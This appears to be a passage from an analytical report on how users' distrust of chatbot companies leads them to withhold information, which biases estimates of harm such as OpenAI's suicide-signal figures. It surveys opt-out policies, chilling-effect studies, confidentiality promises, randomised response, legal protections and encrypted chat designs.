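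*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes scoring only the chatbot's replies, so that a company needs to use less of what people wrote. But a reply can look harmless because the user withheld a fact. Advice to skip dinner may be unremarkable for most dieters but dangerous for someone hiding an eating disorder.

Companies also rely on users to report problems. A report can reveal harm that no classifier would recognise, such as a bad outcome weeks after the conversation. But people who expect the company to use a report against them have little reason to send one.

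### Where distrustful users drop out

| Stage | What a distrustful user may do | What the company has left |
|---|---|---|
| Before a chat | Stay away or use another service | No record |
| During a chat | Leave out or soften a fact | A record that looks complete |
| In the settings | Opt out of training | A chat that safety staff may see but usage researchers may not |
| After a chat | Delete it | A gap in any study that excludes deleted chats |
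| After harm occurs | Report nothing | Harm without a complaint |

These losses multiply. Suppose 100 people have a problem that a company wants to study, and 80 of them use its chatbot. If 60% of the 80 mention the problem, 48 remain. If 90% of those neither delete the chat nor opt out, about 43 remain, and a classifier that catches 80% of them finds about 35. Even a perfect classifier would find only about 43, because the available chats contain no mention of the problem from the other 57 people.

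### What opting out does

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), only some of the companies state that they remove identifying details before training.

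Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and settings of five services in February 2026.

| Service | Trains on chats by default | What happens when a user opts out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Chats stay in the history, but rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training |
| Gemini | Generally, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | New chats no longer stay in the history |
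| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days instead of up to five years, but may still use flagged chats to train safety models |
| Grok | Yes | The service still works, but rating an answer can release the whole conversation for training |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear |

Such rules can change quickly. When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024, Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default, which gave privacy-conscious people a reason to choose Claude. The company reversed that default less than a year later. Someone who had relied on the old policy might reasonably trust the next one less.

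The rule about ratings, which OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms, makes it especially hard to learn from complaints. Suppose someone who has opted out of training discusses an abortion with ChatGPT and receives dangerous advice. If they know the rule, they have to choose between pressing the thumbs-down button and keeping the conversation out of training. If they don't, they may press it and give OpenAI data they had tried to withhold. People who have opted out and know the rule will therefore probably rate mostly conversations that contain nothing private.

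All five companies also reserve the right to let people read conversations. Christakis found that only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface, by telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI gives similar advice on a help page. Users who followed it would leave out many of the facts that monitoring is supposed to find.

Opting out of training does not usually stop safety monitoring. Most of the services reserve the right to use chats for safety after a user opts out, and OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days for this purpose. People who object to this monitoring have to withhold information, use a different service or run a model on their own computer. Christakis notes that a growing number of technically skilled people run their own models.

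### How many people opt out

No company appears to publish the share of its users who opt out of training. Malki et al. (2025), in *Hoovered Up as a Data Point*, surveyed 211 chatbot users in the UK and found that 15 of them (7.1%) had opted out. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

Only 61 of the 211 users (28.9%) knew they could opt out, and about a quarter of those had done it. If everyone learned about the setting and behaved like those 61, the opt-out rate would rise to about 25%. It would probably rise by less, because people who already know about a privacy setting are likely to be more worried than average.

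How a company presents the setting may also matter. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, four of ten students used the opt-out when shown a privacy panel that included it. A fifth student intended to, but decided against it after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's. King and colleagues object to OpenAI's name for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes opting out seem selfish.

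The opt-out rate is a poor measure of distrust because people also protect themselves in other ways. In Malki's survey, 27.0% had removed sensitive information from what they typed and 31.3% had deleted their chat history. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a survey of 906 regular users in the UK, about half claimed to remove sensitive data. Some people delete chats only to tidy up, but deletion could still bias research more than opting out does.

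Suppose 5% of chats concern a sensitive subject, and people delete 30% of those but only 5% of the rest. Sensitive chats would then make up 3.7% of the remaining chats, so a researcher who excluded deleted chats would underestimate the share of sensitive ones by about a quarter.

People may also choose between opting out of training and withholding details. One of the students allowed training on their conversations because they had already disguised most of the important details. Another stopped disguising details after opting out. If many users behave like these two, the training data will include the disguised conversations but not the candid ones.

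People who distrust chatbots may still discuss sensitive subjects with them. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey in which 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Many still discussed health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT. But people who raise a subject may still withhold details. Malki et al. asked people what they would share if a chatbot needed the information for a task. About 21% were not at all willing to share their medical history, and 33% felt the same about their personal life and relationships.

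### Correcting OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent leaves out anyone who keeps such thoughts to themselves. Disclosure rates from medicine and the military give an idea of how much this could matter. About 62% of patients who had had suicidal thoughts had never hidden them from a clinician, and 48% of US service members with a recent mental health diagnosis reported having had care. If ChatGPT's users disclosed at those rates, and OpenAI's system made no mistakes, the true rate would be:

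0.15% ÷ 0.62 = 0.24%, or 0.15% ÷ 0.48 = 0.31%

For every million weekly users, that would be about 2,400 or 3,100 people instead of 1,500.

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because neither disclosure rate measures what people tell a chatbot in a given week. The patients' rate covers every clinician they had ever seen, and the service members were reporting past treatment, not suicidal plans. The military form also asked them directly, whereas ChatGPT's users usually have to raise the subject themselves, so the share who disclose could be far below 48%. It could also be higher than among patients, since people worry less about being judged when they talk to a machine.

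False positives could push the estimate in the other direction. Rearranging the formula for an observed rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (disclosure rate − false-positive rate)

The table applies this to an observed rate of 0.15%.

| Disclosure rate | No false positives | 0.05% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
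| 62% | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 48% | 0.31% | 0.21% | 0.10% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system would clear 999 of every 1,000 unaffected users, but about two-thirds of the users it flagged would be unaffected. If 62% of affected users disclose, false alarms and missed cases cancel out at a false-positive rate of about 0.06%.

Even a good classifier could have a false-positive rate of 0.1% per user. If the system scored each message separately, someone who sent 50 messages in a week would have 50 chances of triggering a false alarm, so an error in one of every 50,000 messages would produce that rate. OpenAI did not publish error rates with the estimate.

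The table also assumes that the system detects everyone who discloses. If it caught only 80% of them, a disclosure rate of 62% would become an effective rate of about 50%, and the corrected figure without false positives would rise from 0.24% to 0.30%. Without knowing these error rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.15% overestimates or underestimates the share of users who are suicidal.

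OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Distrust can be a symptom of psychosis, so disclosure rates from other patients may be a particularly poor guide to how much people with psychosis disclose. Someone who believes that a technology company is spying on them may not tell that company's chatbot.

### When candour changes over time

A company can avoid these problems by tracking changes instead of estimating levels if the disclosure rate stays the same. But suppose 0.25% of users experience some harm in each of two years, and the disclosure rate falls from 60% to 50%. With no false positives, the measured rate falls from 0.15% to 0.125%. The company could easily mistake this drop of a sixth for an improvement in safety.

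False positives would hide some of this change. If 0.1% of users experienced the harm and the system wrongly flagged another 0.1%, the same loss of candour would lower the measured rate from about 0.16% to 0.15%, a drop of only a sixteenth. An almost flat measured rate therefore does not show that users are as open as before.

Some measures depend less on how many people disclose. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and updated model had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses on suicide and self-harm by about 65% in real use. If fewer people raised the subject, that rate would not necessarily change, though it would if the people who stopped were the ones whose conversations were hardest to handle. OpenAI also tested the models on a fixed set of difficult conversations, where users' candour could not affect the result, and the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%.

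OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that future measurements might not be directly comparable. A change in how much people trust the company could have the same effects.

### Whether surveillance makes people hold back

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the news. Traffic had been rising, but it fell suddenly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how the drop is calculated, and then continued to decline.

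The timing fits the idea that people avoided subjects that might look suspicious. Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones, which makes a general decline in Wikipedia traffic a less likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't rule out a loss of interest in terrorism, which rises and falls with the news, and a quieter period after June 2013 could have produced some of the drop. Page counts also can't show who stopped reading or why.

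The result may not apply directly to chatbots. Readers of an article about al-Qaeda reveal only an interest in it, while people who ask a chatbot for help often reveal facts about themselves. Chatbot users also get more personal help, which they may be less willing to give up. If a similar scandal reduced disclosure to chatbots by 20% to 30%, a disclosure rate of 60% would fall to between 42% and 48%, and measured harm would fall in proportion.

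### Courts, police, advertisers and a bankruptcy

Recent events have given chatbot users new reasons for caution. In 2025, during The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. Later that year, US prosecutors cited a suspect's use of ChatGPT in a criminal case over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles.

Companies can also go to the police themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer a conversation to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm. A user who heard about the policy but missed this distinction might keep quiet about suicidal thoughts. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, many of the people who had considered hiding such thoughts feared a visit from emergency services.

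In Malki's survey, 93.4% of respondents considered it plausible that the authorities could use someone's chats as evidence, although only 46.4% had heard of this before. A third were not at all concerned and 14.7% were very concerned. Averaging their answers would hide this split, and the very concerned group may include many of the people with something to fear.

Advertising may trouble more people than training does. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, with personalisation on by default. If users also had memory on, OpenAI used their past chats to choose adverts. About 52% of Malki's respondents were highly concerned about a company selling insights from health conversations to advertisers, compared with 9% for training on chats. OpenAI does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers, but users who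 don't know that may react as if it did.

A company's promises may also become less reassuring when it changes owners. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that state officials were trying to stop the sale of these conversations. Many users had confided in a companion without considering who might later own the company.

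No published figures appear to show that people used chatbots less, or told them less, after any of these events. Some people keep confiding in chatbots despite knowing the risks. Gross (2026) draws on experience of auditing online platforms to discuss the court order on deleted chats in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, but still tells Claude things too private to say out loud.

Message counts could miss a loss of candour, because someone who stops mentioning an illness but keeps asking for recipes may send as many messages as before. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use, but this measure has the same limitation, and the data end in July 2025, before most of these events.

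## What has made people more candid, and what it costs

A company that wants better data from distrustful users can promise confidentiality, collect answers that reveal less, communicate better, or give up some of its access to what people say. κ-trustworthy design and median-based training reduce people's reasons to steer a model, but they don't protect anyone from a court or an employer. Anonymity has the largest measured effect against that fear. In two military studies, about three times as many people reported serious symptoms on anonymous forms as on named ones. But a chatbot company can rarely offer real anonymity, because an account, a payment or the conversation itself may identify the user.

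Among the other remedies, confidentiality promises have the best evidence, followed by randomised response, which uses chance to hide individual answers. Researchers have tested both in experiments, while the evidence for good communication comes only from surveys. Legal protection and private chat technology might do more than any of these, but there is little direct evidence of how much they change what people disclose.

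### Promises of confidentiality

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomised trial with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student listened to a recording of a medical appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

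Of the students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive facts about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. A promise therefore persuaded about one in eight of the students who would otherwise have been unwilling. The published regression found this effect statistically significant, but a simple comparison of the two percentages is less conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 16 percentage points. The promises more clearly increased willingness to see the doctor again, from 53% to 67%.

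Mentioning exceptions roughly halved the benefit of promising confidentiality. Among the students, 72% said they would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, 62% to the one who mentioned exceptions, and 53% to the one who made no promise. A chatbot company whose staff may review chats, and which must obey court orders, can truthfully offer only the weaker promise. The students were responding to an imaginary doctor, and real patients may be more cautious.

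A successful promise would also make problems seem more common, because more users would mention them. A company could measure this effect by first showing the promise to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves.

Survey researchers have found smaller benefits. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 meta-analysis by Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, combined experiments on whether stronger promises of confidentiality make people more willing to respond. The promises had no general benefit, but they helped slightly when the questions were sensitive.

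When a survey's subject is harmless, an elaborate promise of data protection can make people less willing to take part. For *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) wrote to randomly chosen residents of a German town about a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters came with a detailed assurance and a leaflet on data protection. Excluding people who had moved, died or had no phone contact, 41.9% of those who received the plain letter agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those who received the leaflet.

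People who agreed despite the leaflet were more likely to return the questionnaire, so the two groups' overall return rates, 25.8% and 19.0%, were closer than their agreement rates. The researchers call this difference marginally significant, but it comes from only 16 and 12 questionnaires and could easily be due to chance.

In a related experiment with 48 students, those who received the leaflet expected more questions they would dislike answering and thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands. They seem to have assumed that researchers wouldn't stress privacy so much without a reason. A one-sentence promise of anonymity did not have this effect. A chatbot company might therefore do better with a short promise when a user raises a sensitive subject than with a long notice above every conversation. The privacy panel that led students to disguise details in a simulated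 ChatGPT also suggests that drawing attention to privacy can make people share less.

A promise also has to be believable. Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, describes a survey in which almost three-quarters of participants thought a promise of confidentiality would make people more cooperative. Of those who disagreed, 44% said this was because nobody could guarantee the promise would be kept. AI companies face the same difficulty. Many people in DuckDuckGo's survey did not trust them at all to protect their data, and these users, who most need reassurance, may be the least likely to believe it.

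Payment may do more than privacy to get responses from people who would otherwise not answer. Murdoch and colleagues randomly offered Gulf War veterans either $10 or $20 for completing a questionnaire. The larger payment raised the response rate from 52.8% to 68.1%, while the level of privacy made no significant difference. But there was no clear sign that veterans who received more money disclosed more.

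Murdoch and colleagues also found a way to learn which kinds of people were missing from an anonymous survey. They marked each questionnaire with a code that gave only facts many veterans shared, such as age group and branch of service. A chatbot company could similarly label each anonymous rating with a broad user group and see which groups rarely give ratings. However, the researchers disguised their code as part of a return address. If users discovered that a company had hidden a code in this way, they might reasonably conclude that its promise of anonymity was false.

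### Randomised response

A promise of confidentiality works only if people trust whoever holds the data. In 1965, Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed a method that requires less trust, because the researcher never learns for certain what any one person has done. If the subject is illegal drug use, it works like this:

1. The participant spins a spinner that nobody else can see. With probability p, it selects the statement "I have used the drug". Otherwise, it selects "I have never used the drug".
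2. The participant says "yes" if the selected statement is true of them and "no" if it isn't, without revealing which statement it was.
3. The researcher, who knows p, estimates the rate of drug use from the share of participants who said "yes".

People who have used the drug say "yes" when the spinner selects the first statement, and everyone else says "yes" when it selects the second. This gives:

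observed "yes" rate = true rate × p + (1 − true rate) × (1 − p)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed "yes" rate − (1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 35% of participants say "yes", the true rate is (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 20%. The method fails if p is exactly 0.5, because half of the participants would say "yes" whatever the true rate was.

The protection is only partial. Of every 100 people in this example, 15 drug users and 20 others say "yes", so someone who says "yes" has a 43% chance of being a drug user, up from 20% before they answered. Moving p closer to 0.5 would hide more but make the estimate less precise.

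The main drawback of randomised response is that it needs a larger sample. With n participants, the variance of the estimate is 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ (0.5² × n) = 0.91 ÷ n. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance would be 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ n = 0.16 ÷ n. Randomised response therefore needs about 5.7 times as many people (0.91 ÷ 0.16) for the same precision.

If people conceal their drug use when asked directly, the resulting estimate is biased however many people take part. The table shows how large a sample must be before randomised response has a smaller average squared error than direct questioning, assuming everyone follows its rules and the true rate of drug use is 20%.

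| Disclosure rate with a direct question | Rate the direct question would show | Sample size above which randomised response is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | About 1,900 |
| 70% | 14% | About 220 |
| 50% | 10% | About 80 |

Software companies use the same idea in local differential privacy, in which a device adds random noise to data before sending them. A number called ε limits how much a report can reveal, since no one may be more than e^ε times as likely as anyone else to send it. In the spinner example, drug users say "yes" 75% of the time and others 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is about 1.1. Google built a version into Chrome to collect statistics about settings, and Apple has used another to learn which emoji are popular.

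A chatbot app could protect preference data in this way by randomly reversing a quarter of users' choices between two answers. If 60% of users preferred answer A, the company would see 55% choosing it (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). This would halve A's lead but not reverse it, so with enough data the reward model could still learn which answer people preferred. However, the company would still have the conversation the user was rating, and a conversation can't be reversed like a yes-or-no answer.

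Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If an app asked someone the same question nine times and added fresh noise each time, most of the nine reports would match the truth about 95% of the time. To prevent this, the app would have to reuse the first noisy answer or limit how often it asked.

Measuring rare problems with randomised response takes very large samples. If 0.15% of users had suicidal plans, randomised response with p = 0.75 would need about 500 times as many people as a direct question answered honestly. To estimate that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size, a company would need answers from about 33 million users, which only the largest chatbot companies could attempt to collect.

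### Whether people trust the spinner

Randomised response has had mixed results in practice. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) combined six studies in which researchers already knew the truth about each participant. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. In the five studies that compared methods directly, randomised response did better in three but worse than face-to-face interviews in two.

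In 32 further studies, the researchers didn't know the truth and generally assumed that a higher reported rate of embarrassing behaviour was more accurate. By that standard, randomised response did better on about three-quarters of the questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive subjects. But a higher rate can also come from people who misunderstand the instructions.

An election provided a better test. Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth* reports that Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro asked 2,655 voters how they had voted on a 2011 Mississippi proposal to give embryos legal personhood. The proposal had failed, although polls had predicted it would pass. Randomised response came closer to the official result than a direct question.

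*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments and finds that randomized response could produce lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions. Some participants worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. In the spinner example, 20 of every 100 people are non-users who should say "yes". If half of them said "no" to be safe, the observed rate would drop from 35% to 25%, and the estimate would drop from 20% to zero.

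Researchers may learn less even when people become more honest. *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* describes a laboratory experiment in which Stanley Warner's method, which adds noise to answers, made truthful answers more common. But the answers contained less information overall than answers to a direct question, because the noise outweighed the gain in honesty.

People can understand the method without trusting it. De Schrijver's *Sample Survey on Sensitive Topics* (2012) tried two versions in an online survey of 272 people about unethical behaviour at work. Most participants were highly educated, and they generally understood the instructions. De Schrijver describes their trust as low, although their average confidence that their answers were secret was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 6. No group answered direct questions, so the survey can't show whether randomisation raised or lowered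 trust.

One participant suspected that the survey had recorded their internet address, and another would have preferred real dice to electronic ones. De Schrijver also cites a study by Coutts and Jann in which most people understood the instructions but only a minority trusted the guarantee of anonymity. A chatbot company would face the same problem, because users who distrust it have little reason to trust a random number generator in its app. Letting users toss their own coin, or letting outside experts inspect the software, might help.

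### Better communication

Doctors may be able to encourage candour by listening and explaining things well. Ajayi and colleagues used seven questions to score how 7,738 women rated their communication with health workers over the past year, on a scale from 7 to 28. The questions included whether health workers paid attention to the women's feelings and gave them a chance to ask everything they wanted. Each additional point was associated with 7% lower odds of ever having withheld information over privacy concerns (adjusted odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.95).

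Even if better communication caused this difference, the effect would be modest. The average score was 23.5, so a woman with that score could gain at most 4.5 points. That would multiply her odds of withholding by 0.93^4.5 = 0.72, lowering a withholding rate of 10.8% to about 8%.

The survey can't show that communication was the cause. As with the link between poor care and withholding, the withholding may have come first. Distrust of health workers may also lead women both to rate the same conversation lower and to disclose less. Ajayi and colleagues adjusted for age, race, income, distress and other characteristics, but not for trust or stigma, which the survey did not measure. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to communication training could separate these explanations.

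Chatbot companies could run such a trial more easily than hospitals, for example by randomly varying whether a chatbot explains why it is asking a sensitive question and comparing how often users answer. A friendly manner can also encourage people to disclose more, but it doesn't make disclosure any safer. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it seems caring has no extra protection from a subpoena, and may trust it much less if their words later appear in court.

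### Legal protection

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has dealt with a similar problem by limiting how it can use what people tell it. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA reports of mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

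The scheme also gives people a reason to report. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, if they meet other conditions, such as having no recent violations. The scheme receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests that many people will report their own mistakes under such terms. But the count doesn't show what share of mistakes they report, and there is no comparable group of pilots without the scheme to show how much it increases candour.

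An AI version could have an independent body collect reports of harm from users, remove their names and pass the reports to developers. Companies could agree not to close the accounts of users who broke their rules and then reported what happened. But companies couldn't protect users from prosecution, so those who feared it would also need immunity from the government.

In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality prohibits researchers from giving a court identifiable, sensitive information about a participant without that participant's consent. Since 2017, the National Institutes of Health has automatically issued certificates for research it funds that collects such information, and other researchers can apply for one. The protection has exceptions, such as when a law requires researchers to report child abuse or an infectious disease.

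A certificate could cover a university study in which volunteers discussed drug use with a chatbot. It would not cover ordinary use of a commercial chatbot, because that isn't research. A certificate can make people more candid only if they know about it and believe it will work.

A legal privilege for AI chats would reach many more people. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that conversations with AI should have protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. But when Christakis examined the main services in early 2026, chats still had nothing resembling professional secrecy. US law also appears to have no general privilege for them.

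Such a privilege could reassure someone who wants to ask about an abortion but fears that prosecutors will obtain the chat. It would not by itself stop the company from training on the conversation or using it to choose adverts. It could also keep evidence of serious crimes out of court. If companies could invoke the privilege, they might use it to hide harm their chatbots had caused. Lawmakers could avoid this last problem by letting only the user decide whether to release a conversation.

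### Private chats

Technical protection limits what a company can see or keep. The most common form is the temporary chat, which some services call "incognito" or "private". According to Christakis, temporary chats generally stay out of the user's history and training, and they limit or disable the chatbot's memory. The company can usually still keep them for a short time for security and to prevent abuse, so they offer little protection to a user who fears being referred to the police.

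With encrypted processing, the user's device encrypts the conversation, and the company's servers decrypt it only inside protected hardware meant to keep staff from reading it. Before sending anything, the device can check which software the server is running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, works this way. Users still have to trust the hardware and the experts who inspect the software, but they rely less on the company's promises.

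Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would strictly limit how long the company keeps chats, ban training and advertising, minimize human review and use cryptographic protection. The mode is meant to allow safety monitoring. Christakis doesn't prescribe a single technical design and says the proposal needs testing.

| Protection | What the developer loses | What the developer may still see |
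|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Training data and long-term history | The full text for a short time |
| Sealed Mode (proposed) | Training and advertising data, and most human review | Limited safety information, depending on the design |
| Encrypted processing | Readable text | The time and size of messages, and any totals the system releases |
| Model on the user's own device | All conversations | Only what the user chooses to report |

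Private chats could make users more candid while making the developer's data worse. Suppose that 100 users have suicidal thoughts and that half of them would mention these in an ordinary chat. If 50 of the 100 switched to an encrypted mode in which 80% mention them, 40 people would do so in encrypted chats and 25 in ordinary ones, raising the total from 50 to 65. The developer would see only the 25 and might conclude that the problem had halved.

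A company could recover some of this information by running a classifier inside the protected hardware and releasing only totals. It could add random noise to each result first, as in local differential privacy. The company could then estimate how many people were in danger, but it could not identify them or read what had gone wrong.

### When someone is in danger

Privacy protections that make people more candid can also prevent others from helping them. If a user tells a chatbot that they have taken an overdose, a company that can identify them may be able to send an ambulance. If the system is fully encrypted, the chatbot can only urge them to call for help. They may be too ill to call, or too determined to die. Supporters of monitoring can reasonably argue that no improvement in training data justifies letting them die.

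People who expect an intervention may hide that they are in danger, as many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants did with suicidal thoughts. Ajayi and colleagues cite research on domestic violence in which about one in three survivors had not sought help because of laws that require professionals to report abuse. A company that keeps the power to intervene may hear from fewer of the people it wants to help.

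The adolescents' trial gives a rough way to compare these effects. Since 72% would return to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality and 62% to one who mentioned exceptions, the exceptions would have to make each visit about 16% more useful on average to make up for the lost visits (72 ÷ 62 = 1.16). Exceptions that occasionally save a life could easily do that. But this assumes that the adolescents who stay away are in no more danger than those who return. If they are in more danger, the exceptions would have to do more good.

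Exceptions to confidentiality may also deter people they don't apply to, as when military personnel overestimate what clinicians must tell commanders. A chatbot company that intervened only when someone's life was in immediate danger could still frighten users who just wanted to talk about feeling depressed. Stating the rule clearly might reduce this, but only among people who believed the company.

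The case for monitoring is different when a user threatens other people. If someone planning an attack is more candid with a chatbot, that protects the victims only if the chatbot talks the attacker out of it or somebody else finds out. A company may also need to connect several accounts or conversations, because each request can look harmless on its own. Encryption that hides all the conversations from the company would prevent this.

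Monitoring everyone to find such people exposes many more users who have done nothing wrong. It may also miss the most capable attackers, who can run a model on their own computers. As a compromise, a company could offer encrypted chats only for subjects such as health and have the chatbot refuse dangerous requests in them. Attackers could still pretend to be patients, and the company would be less likely to notice a pattern across their chats.

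A company could ask users at risk of suicide whether they would want someone to contact them in a crisis. Some would probably agree, since a few of Knorr and Ammerman's participants said that knowing someone would check on them made it easier to be honest. Those most afraid of the police or a hospital would probably refuse. They might still tell the chatbot the truth, but the company could not send help.
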